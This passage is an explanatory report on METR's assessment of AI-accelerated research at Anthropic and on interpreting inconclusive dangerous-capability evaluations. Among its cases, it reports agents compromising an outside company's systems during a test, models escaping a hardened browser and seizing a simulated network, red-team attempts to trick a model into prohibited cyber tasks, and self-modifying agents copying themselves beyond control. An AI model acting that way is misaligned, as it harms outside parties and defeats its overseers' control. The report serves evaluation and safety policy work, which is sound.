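The newest models raised this estimate considerably. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic's progress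 had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. An outsider without the internal scores would have struggled to rule this out.

The philosopher Toby Ord still finds a version of this argument plausible. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs tend to produce a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that Ord gets a speed-up of only about 1.4 after allowing for the jump. In the example above, 5 of the 19 points would then come from the jump and 14 from ordinary progress.

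| Source of the estimate | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's estimate in September |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 | Anthropic's estimate without the newest models |
| METR, index only | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Index including unreleased models |
| METR, overall | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) | Judgement based on all the evidence |
| Ord | About 1.4 | Index with an allowance for a jump at Mythos |

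Ord's estimate falls outside METR's 95% interval but inside its wider range. The interval allows for noise around one kind of trend, but Ord questions whether that trend is the right one. METR tried other statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out some models, and nearly every version still gave a factor of around two. These results make it unlikely that one odd benchmark produced the finding, but they don't refute Ord's reading.

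The index may also exaggerate the speed-up because it covers tasks that are easy to grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caution that less well-defined work may not have improved as quickly. The speed-up may also reflect unusually slow earlier progress at Anthropic. It looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models, which METR thinks could mean that Anthropic was catching up or that its models were less tuned to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but found it convincing.

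The index may also be too low. METR notes that some growth rates had risen further and that the index had sometimes understated progress in real-world use. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where benchmark scores did not accelerate much even as AI solved famous open problems.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It reached this estimate partly by ruling out other explanations.

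The most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration was computing power. Anthropic was using more of it to train models, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If a company's training compute doubles every six months both before and after its progress speeds up, the extra compute may explain much of the progress in both periods, but not why progress became faster.

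New data, hiring or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration. METR thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but did not think they could explain why the faster pace continued. The faster progress began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which is consistent with AI assistance being a cause. Anthropic's researchers told METR that Claude had greatly sped up their work, for instance by letting them try many more ideas.

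These observations make it plausible that AI contributed a lot, but they are not enough to establish a figure as specific as 80%. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure.

Some critics think computing power deserves more of the credit. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI, reports that sceptics, including Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, questioned the study's rigour or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. The newsletter adds that METR ruled out only the compute Anthropic uses for training. Anthropic has enormously increased the compute it uses to run the models that write its code, design experiments and create training data.

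METR had figures on how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents, so it did not overlook this spending. The objection also fits METR's explanation fairly well, because running thousands of copies of Claude is one way of using AI for research. The objection matters more for forecasts, because if Anthropic has to keep buying much more computing power to maintain the faster pace, the pace may fall when spending stops growing.

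Hyperdimensional also distinguishes weak recursion, where a technology helps people make better versions of it, from strong recursion, where the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Using iron tools to make more iron is an example of weak recursion. METR's results are good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic. METR learned that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

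### Staff who feel 12 times as productive

In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, users of Mythos 5 had estimated about half that. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because making individuals faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

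AI can speed up particular tasks much more than it speeds up a company's overall progress. If AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at 60% of the job and no faster at the rest, the whole job takes 0.4 + 0.6/12 = 0.45 of the original time, so the researcher is only about 2.2 times as fast overall. If the researcher then has to wait for a training run or for computing power that colleagues are using, the company gains even less.

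People also mean different things by productivity. Someone might use AI to make ten charts in the time it once took to make one, even though only two are useful. In its own survey, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about increases in speed and in the value of the work. METR regards such surveys as useful because they are cheap and can address questions that would otherwise be almost impossible to study, but flawed because respondents find it hard to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

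In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research examined what an earlier estimate of a fourfold productivity gain would imply. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would do equally well without AI if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that AI was helping this much.

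Using the mean can make the estimates look even higher. *wunan's Shortform* quotes a discussion of a survey in which heavy users of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, reported a median speed-up factor of 2 and a mean above 3. A few very large answers can raise the mean this way. If nine people report a factor of 2 and one reports 12, the median is 2 but the mean is 3.

Code output can be counted without asking people for their impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. But the company acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

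Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues that eight times as much code implies that researchers' total output had more than doubled because of coding agents. The answer depends on how important code is to research. In one simple model,

research output = code^s × other work^(1−s),

where s is the importance of code. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^s. This is 2 if s is one third, but only about 1.5 if s is one fifth. Kwa also assumes that new code is as good and as concise as old code. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

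An experiment could avoid some of these problems by randomly deciding which tasks people may do with AI. When METR ran such an experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence of its present effect, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

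Repeating the experiment has become difficult because METR has had trouble recruiting developers willing to do some of their work without AI. The people who refuse are probably those who benefit most from it. Suppose AI makes half of all developers three times as fast and the other half 1.2 times as fast. If everyone in the first half refuses to take part, the experiment will find a speed-up of only 1.2 times.

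Even if a team at Anthropic agreed to stop using Claude and serve as a control group, it would still depend on software that Claude had written and experiments Claude had helped design. The team could show how much harder its work became without direct access to Claude, but not how fast the whole company would have progressed without AI.

### What METR could not publish

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its redactions included the detailed description of what METR had seen and METR's analysis of what might slow Anthropic down. In a few cases, Anthropic had withheld the relevant information from METR because it considered the information too sensitive.

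METR's agreement with Anthropic let it disclose whether redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them. METR also published its overall conclusions freely, along with a table of the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they protected, and that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which covered four companies, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

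The disclosure changes how readers should treat criticism of the index. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the index was simply the part Anthropic had not redacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR said the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Without this disclosure, readers might reasonably have assumed that METR's whole case depended on the index and that a successful objection to the index would defeat the case.

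But readers can't check whether the redacted evidence is as strong as METR thinks. David Holtz, an OpenAI researcher commenting in a personal capacity, was among the study's sceptics, and Hyperdimensional attributes the complaint that it lacks rigour largely to the redactions. The redactions are a fair reason not to treat the result as established, though they aren't evidence that METR was wrong.

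Publishing all the redacted evidence might still not settle how large the acceleration is. METR notes that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic are very unsure how to combine it. Other experts could propose better interpretations if they saw the evidence, but they might also disagree.

The redactions matter even more for METR's forecast. METR saw no evidence of major limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its conclusion. Because Anthropic removed the supporting analysis, outsiders can't tell which possible limits METR examined closely and which it might have missed.

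Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In the reply, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, McCandlish argued that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The evidence that would best explain the acceleration could also help someone reproduce it, but people outside METR and Anthropic could still examine it. Thezvi suggests that the US Congress should ask for the full report, which it could read without publishing the technical details.

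Evaluators and companies were also negotiating better terms for future work. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this accurately described all its discussions. By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, under an arrangement separate from the 11-week investigation.

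According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto the METR team's findings on risks but can demand narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Its objections should help readers tell which redactions it considers excessive, although they will still have to trust METR about the hidden information. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators. AI companies give METR free access to models, but METR does not accept payment for its work.

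### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

A few days before METR published its assessment, Anthropic warned investors in a securities filing that it might "imminently" reach its threshold. According to Hyperdimensional, the filing described this threshold as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". After reading METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

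McCandlish shared many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and did not settle the question. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where the company stood against its policy.

The index could not settle the matter either, because METR's 95% interval extends well below 2 and well above it.

The threshold is also hard to apply because "attributable to AI" can be read in two ways. It may mean that AI alone must double the pace of progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the old pace. If AI caused 80% of this increase, Anthropic without AI would still have progressed at about 1.18 times the old pace, so AI would have made it 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6 times, as fast as it would otherwise have been. For AI alone to double the pace, with its share of the increase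 still at 80%, total progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before, which is still within METR's interval. If the threshold instead requires only that total progress doubles and that AI is the main cause, Anthropic was much closer to it.

In a later filing, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic reversed its position and acknowledged that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and on what it expected from its next models. Anthropic had the best access to the evidence and had previously placed itself below the threshold, so its admission is stronger evidence than another denial would have been. But because the admission relied partly on a forecast, it does not show that AI had already doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. Anthropic was still evaluating the implications and had not decided how to respond.

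## What an inconclusive result is evidence for

For much of 2026, the evidence was compatible with Anthropic being on either side of its threshold. Even an inconclusive result like this can make a property more or less likely, depending on how often systems with the property and systems without it produce such results.

### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether an agent can break into a well-defended company network, and thinks beforehand that there is a 10% chance that it can. If the agent has this ability, the test reveals it with probability d. If the agent lacks it, the test never reports it by mistake. When the test finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the agent has the ability anyway:

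0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9).

| Chance that the test reveals the ability, if the agent has it | Chance that the agent has the ability after the test finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Failing to find an ability is evidence that the agent lacks it only to the degree that the test would have found the ability if it were there. A statistical upper bound calculated from trials in which the ability never appeared accounts for chance, but not for a test that is poor at drawing out what the agent can do.

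In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) were early to point out that when a model completes a task, the evaluator knows it can do at least that much, but when it fails, the evaluator may only have tested it badly. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common type of memory bug. When a project called Naptime ran the same model with better supporting software, the model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

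A success can also mislead, for example if the model saw the answers in training, but an evaluator can check for this by changing the questions. An evaluator cannot rule out a misleading failure this way, because there is always another tool or prompt that nobody has tried.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a system can do. This is right if an upper bound has to be certain, but failing to find an ability can still be informative. An evaluator who gives the model good tools, removes its tendency to refuse and has found the same ability in similar models has a much higher d than one who pastes in a few questions. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of misuse this way if they are better than any attacker at drawing out dangerous abilities. That standard doesn't help with a system acting on its own,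 which might use abilities that no human evaluator discovered.

### Why an inconclusive result need not be neutral

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 systems are dangerous, and a test can show that a system is dangerous, show that it is safe, or be inconclusive. The test is inconclusive for 60% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones.

| Result | Dangerous systems | Safe systems | Chance that a system with this result is dangerous |
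|---|---|---|---|
| Danger shown | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Inconclusive | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Cleared | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |

An inconclusive result raises the probability of danger from 10% to 60/240, or 25%. Odds make the calculation simpler. They start at 1 to 9 and become 3 to 9, because dangerous systems are three times as likely as safe ones to give an inconclusive result.

Reporting both of the last two results as "no danger found" would hide this difference. Of the 970 systems in those two rows, 70 (about 7%) are dangerous. A reader would be somewhat reassured about a system whose actual result had raised its probability of being dangerous to two and a half times what it was before the test.

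How an inconclusive result changes the probability that a system is dangerous depends on why the test was inconclusive. If a power cut stopped the test, dangerous and safe systems are equally likely to give that result, so the probability stays at 10%. If the system couldn't work out how to use the test software, it is probably less capable than the assessor feared. But if it solved every task, so the test couldn't set an upper limit on its abilities, the result is evidence of danger, because a weak system would have failed and the assessor would have cleared it.

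Anthropic met this last case when testing its models on biology. When Anthropic (2026) revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for when a model needs stronger safeguards, it described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either.

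A second inconclusive result often provides much less evidence than the first. If the two results were independent, the odds in the example would triple again and reach 9 to 9, a 50% probability of danger. If both tests were inconclusive because they used the same easy questions, the second would add almost no evidence.

### Where the likelihoods could come from

The 60% and 20% in the example are invented, and assessors rarely have real figures. The best way to get them would be to run the same test on systems whose status is known. Researchers could train some models to have a dangerous ability, leave it out of others, and count how often evaluators who don't know which is which reach no conclusion. The figures would apply to a new system only if it resembled these models, which becomes less likely as it keeps changing.

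An organisation can also learn from past cases by keeping records of its inconclusive assessments and later checking how many of the systems turned out to be dangerous. Few such cases exist so far, and the ones that turn out badly are easier to notice than the ones that stay unresolved.

If nobody knows the likelihoods, the assessor can try a range. Suppose the prior probability of danger is 10%, and experts agree only that a dangerous system is between half as likely and five times as likely as a safe one to give an inconclusive result. The probability of danger after that result is then between 5% and 36%. If the developer would take the same action at 5% as at 36%, nobody needs a more precise figure.

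Otherwise, the assessor can work backwards from the decision. Suppose the developer would restrict the system if the probability of danger were above 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, the result would lead to a restriction only if it were more than 2.25 times as likely for a dangerous system as for a safe one. Experts may be able to judge whether the ratio is above or below 2.25 even if they can't agree on its value.

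The prior probability matters as much as the likelihood ratio. An inconclusive result that triples the odds raises a 2% probability to about 6%, and a 30% probability to 56%. Other evidence can also outweigh an inconclusive result. For example, METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below a high threshold even though the measurement of its time horizon had failed.

### Three defaults for decisions

People usually have to decide what to do with a system before its properties are settled, and one default is to assume that a dangerous property is absent until a test shows it. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, AI companies relied on this for a couple of years, arguing that a model that can't do dangerous things must be safe to release. The argument was reasonable while models failed easy tests, since a model that can't pass a biology quiz is unlikely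 to be much help with a bioweapon. But in September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on a two-month-old benchmark for correcting laboratory instructions, close to the human experts' score of about 79%. A score like this doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but a company can no longer cite the model's lack of ability as a reason to think it is safe.

The opposite default is to assume the property is present until someone rules it out. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, just as medicines regulators require a company to show that a drug is safe before selling it.

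A decision-maker can also weigh the expected costs. Suppose unrestricted use of a system brings one unit of benefit if it is safe and does four units of harm if it is dangerous. If p is the probability of danger, unrestricted use is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 4,

which means when p is below 20%. The developer should then allow a system with a 10% chance of being dangerous and restrict one with a 25% chance.

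Weighing the possible harms of each choice makes the best use of the evidence, but it requires estimates of harms that have never happened, and a developer who wants to release a model can choose estimates that favour release. A fixed default is cruder but harder to manipulate. The two approaches agree when the possible harm is extreme. If the harm were 999 units instead of four, the limit would be 0.1%, and even a system that passed the test in the example would need restrictions, because it would still have a 1.4% chance of being dangerous.

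### Precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections. It had designed them for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 was such a model. But Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests, and some outside testers found that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic therefore could not rule out that the protections were necessary.

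The presumption of danger was fairly narrow, because Anthropic erred on the side of caution only once there were signs of danger. It ruled out a need for the next level of protection, and it judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 came nowhere near the threshold.

The safeguards were also narrow. Separate AI models screened conversations and blocked a limited range of information about biological weapons, and other measures made the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic expected the screening to block some legitimate requests, and it offered exemptions to vetted organisations. It also kept the option of removing the protections if it later found them unnecessary.

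### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI faced a similar question about Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

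OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading AI developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

The precautions took substantial computing power and delayed work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Eleven days after the announcement, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks, but it attributed this partly to a separate incident in which other agents compromised an outside company's systems during a test.

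OpenAI applies the same presumption to individual alarms. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The uncertainty about Astra lasted less than four weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concludes that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI worried that the training data might have included material from the benchmark, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

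In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) added evidence from outside the company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to find their own route to taking over the network's research section. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. If the attempts were independent, its true success rate on this network is at least 78%, at 95% confidence.

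This is good evidence for the second condition in OpenAI's definition, an attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. The evidence is weaker than 12 out of 12 suggests, because Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, which is appropriate for measuring what the models can do but not for predicting what a member of the public could do with them.

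The evidence for the first condition is more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which the model had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. Meeting one condition is enough, so those failures don't cancel the successes elsewhere. The failures also don't show that Elite challenges are beyond the model, because better software or a larger budget might change the result.

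OpenAI's caution would have been reasonable in August even if Astra had later turned out to be less capable. One correct suspicion is also weak evidence of how often such suspicions are correct.

### Ending a presumption of danger

If no test can prove that a capability is absent, a rule that presumes danger until proven otherwise will never allow a system to be released. Anthropic's experience with biology partly supports this objection. Nine months after it released Opus 4, the evidence about its models' biological risk was still ambiguous. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous too, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

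A developer can avoid a permanent presumption of danger by setting a standard short of proof. Suppose it will lift the restrictions once the probability of danger is below 1%, and an inconclusive test has raised that probability to 25%. If a better test that catches 90% of dangerous systems then finds nothing, the probability falls to about 3%. A second, independent test of the same quality that also finds nothing lowers it to about 0.3%. This works only if tests that good exist and have different weaknesses.

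The developer can also ease the restrictions without settling the original question. In Transformer's account, Lawrence Chan of METR expected the safety argument to change from "the AI cannot do dangerous things" to "it can't do them while closely watched". OpenAI relied on a version of the second argument for Astra. It believed the model was dangerous but prepared to release it because it judged the safeguards sufficient. The assessor then has to test the safeguards, and those tests can also be inconclusive. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into helping with prohibited cyber tasks, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, so other safeguards have to stop the rest.

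### Costs to harmless systems

In the worked example, 180 of the 240 systems with inconclusive results are safe, so a rule that restricts all of them is wrong three times out of four. Restrictions can also burden users when the system is dangerous. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security and long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security.

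Narrow safeguards are the best reply. Screening for a few topics restricts users much less than withholding the model, and exemptions can help people with a legitimate need, such as biologists or network defenders. Anthropic found that it could implement the Opus 4 protections at a reasonable cost. It also warned that this might not be true of the protections more capable models will need, and that some of those may be impossible without help from governments or other companies.

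A unilateral pause is harder to defend. According to Axios, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause training, on the grounds that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued. Competitors also limit how much a pause can achieve. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, expects models comparable to Astra in capability to be freely downloadable during 2027, because freely downloadable models are only four to six months behind the leaders. A few months' delay is still valuable if defenders use it to fix vulnerable systems, but much less so if they don't, and a developer considering a pause should ask which is more likely.

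### Developers who gain from vague tests

If evaluators presume a property is absent until someone demonstrates it, a developer benefits from a test too weak to detect it. Presuming the property is present removes most of this advantage, because the developer then faces restrictions until it produces better evidence.

In August 2026, while OpenAI was pausing work on Astra, Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic still rated the most serious risks as low and did not slow development broadly, although its best tests had saturated. Anthropic was judging different risks and had other evidence, so it may have been right. But if it had been required to rule those risks out, the loss of useful tests would have made it harder to justify continuing as before.

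Even with the burden of proof reversed, a developer may prefer "we cannot rule it out" to a definite finding of danger, because a definite finding would put more pressure on governments and other companies to act. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for industry-wide action, although it had added safeguards to its own models.

One remedy is to require the same safeguards whether a test shows a danger or fails to rule it out, so that the developer gains nothing from an inconclusive result. Outside testers should also help choose the tests. If a developer declines to run a cheap and decisive test, an assessor can reasonably treat this as evidence of danger, since developers with something to hide have more reason to decline. This evidence is weaker if the test would be expensive or would expose trade secrets.

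### Why decisions about self-modifying systems should expire

Naptime's researchers improved GPT-4 Turbo's results by changing only the software around it. An agent that can write its own tools might make such a change by itself after the assessment. Barnett and Thiergart argue against thinking of a system's capabilities as fixed if it can learn new ones autonomously. A decision about such a system therefore needs an end date, whichever default the decision-maker used.

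Suppose the one unit of benefit and four units of harm in the earlier example are monthly figures. At a 10% probability of danger, unrestricted use brings an expected gain of 0.5 units a month, so the developer approves it for one month. The system then modifies itself. The assessor again starts from 10%, but the test of the new version is inconclusive, which raises the probability to 25%. Another month of unrestricted use would now bring an expected loss of 0.25 units. The one-month approval expires, but a permanent one would have allowed unrestricted use to continue until somebody revoked it. Restrictions should have a review date for the same reason. If the test had cleared the new version, the probability of danger would be 1.4%, and the developer could remove restrictions that were no longer justified.

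The period should be short, because forecasts of AI capabilities are often wrong. Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest network, but that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. Barnett and Thiergart point out that dangerous abilities could also appear at the same time as the milder ones that developers often hope will come first and give a warning. This could happen, for instance, if a new way of using the model improves both at once.

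An end date is useful only if the developer can still reverse the decision when that date arrives. A company can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has published. Similarly, restoring an earlier version of an agent doesn't remove copies the agent has made elsewhere or undo its part in training a successor. Barnett and Thiergart warn that training a powerful model and using it internally could lead to a loss of control before anyone releases it, so the same caution applies to starting a training run. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August while the company improved its safeguards. The company restarted it on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

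## How a report should state that a property was not determined

The people who decide whether to restrict a system often see only its evaluation report. If the report presents an inconclusive test as a pass, they will treat the system as cleared. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) describes an example from Anthropic. When the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it acknowledged that one of its biology tests was saturated and could no longer rule out a dangerous capability. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the test's threshold and did not mention the earlier warning.

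### Results without an argument

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seldom explained why their results indicated safety, or what results would have changed their minds. OpenAI judged that its model o3 could not yet give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, though it was close. But o3 scored near the maximum on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its judgement, but its report did not give them.

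A company can also reach a true conclusion from evidence that doesn't support it. Meta concluded from weak test results that one of its models had no dangerous hacking abilities, but other researchers got much higher scores when they repeated the tests with better prompts and tools. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests had not established this.

One reader replied that high thresholds are defensible because benchmark questions are short and don't require the long-term memory that real projects need. The argument is reasonable, and a company that accepts it could explain it in two sentences of its report. Stein-Perlman also calls some of the examples cherry-picked, so they don't show how common these faults are.

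### A reporting standard and what audits have found

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They expect it would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects, including AI self-improvement.

The most useful criterion for inconclusive results is that the developer should state which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before the test. In one of the sample texts, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills, while a score of 60% or more is only some evidence that it has them, and further testing is needed. A developer that commits to these thresholds in advance can't later present 65% as a pass.

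Under the standard, developers should also report the exact version tested, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs and a confidence interval. They should describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean, and the evidence that would have changed their conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, they can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include its statement in the report.

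STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for honestly describing a bad test. The description is still useful because it lets an outsider see that the test was bad.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, and no report met the other seven. None of the three companies specified concrete conditions that would prove its conclusion wrong.

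The audit also shows how leaving out a detail can change what a result appears to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's designers required the model to find every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The single-answer version may have been too easy to show the difference. OpenAI mentioned the format, but not that it might have hidden an improvement.

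Larger audits in 2026 found similar gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported results. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time. A reader who sees only one organisation's score cannot detect such a disagreement. Most of these benchmarks measure ordinary abilities, so the figures are weak evidence about safety tests in particular.

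The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave none of nine companies more than a C+ for risk assessment. The index also found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and that companies rarely define their danger thresholds in numbers. The grades reflect the judgement of a panel of seven experts, and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but the finding about thresholds is easy to check. It matters here because nobody can show that a result is inconclusive about a threshold that has no definite value.

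### Describing the access an evaluator had

An outside evaluator may find nothing because the developer gave them too little time or access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time and deeper access make evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability. They can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators can rerun a test that gave an alarming result.

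Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that a report could name:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only | Minimal |
| AL2 | Limited access to its internal workings | Substantial |
| AL3 | Full access, including further training | Comprehensive |

They suggest that AL1 might be enough for a minor update, and AL3 for a model with a large jump in capability. These labels are convenient summaries, but an assessor should still list the time available and what they could not see. For example, an evaluator might have deep access to a self-modifying agent's model weights but not to its memory, which could be the one item that matters.

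*Audit Cards* (2025) similarly proposes that assessors document the circumstances of an audit, including its assumptions and limitations, separately from their description of the AI system.

### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can use a voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits them to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. On paper this is a presumption of danger, since a risk that nobody has managed to assess has not been found acceptable. But developers make the determination themselves and can choose their own criteria if they justify them.

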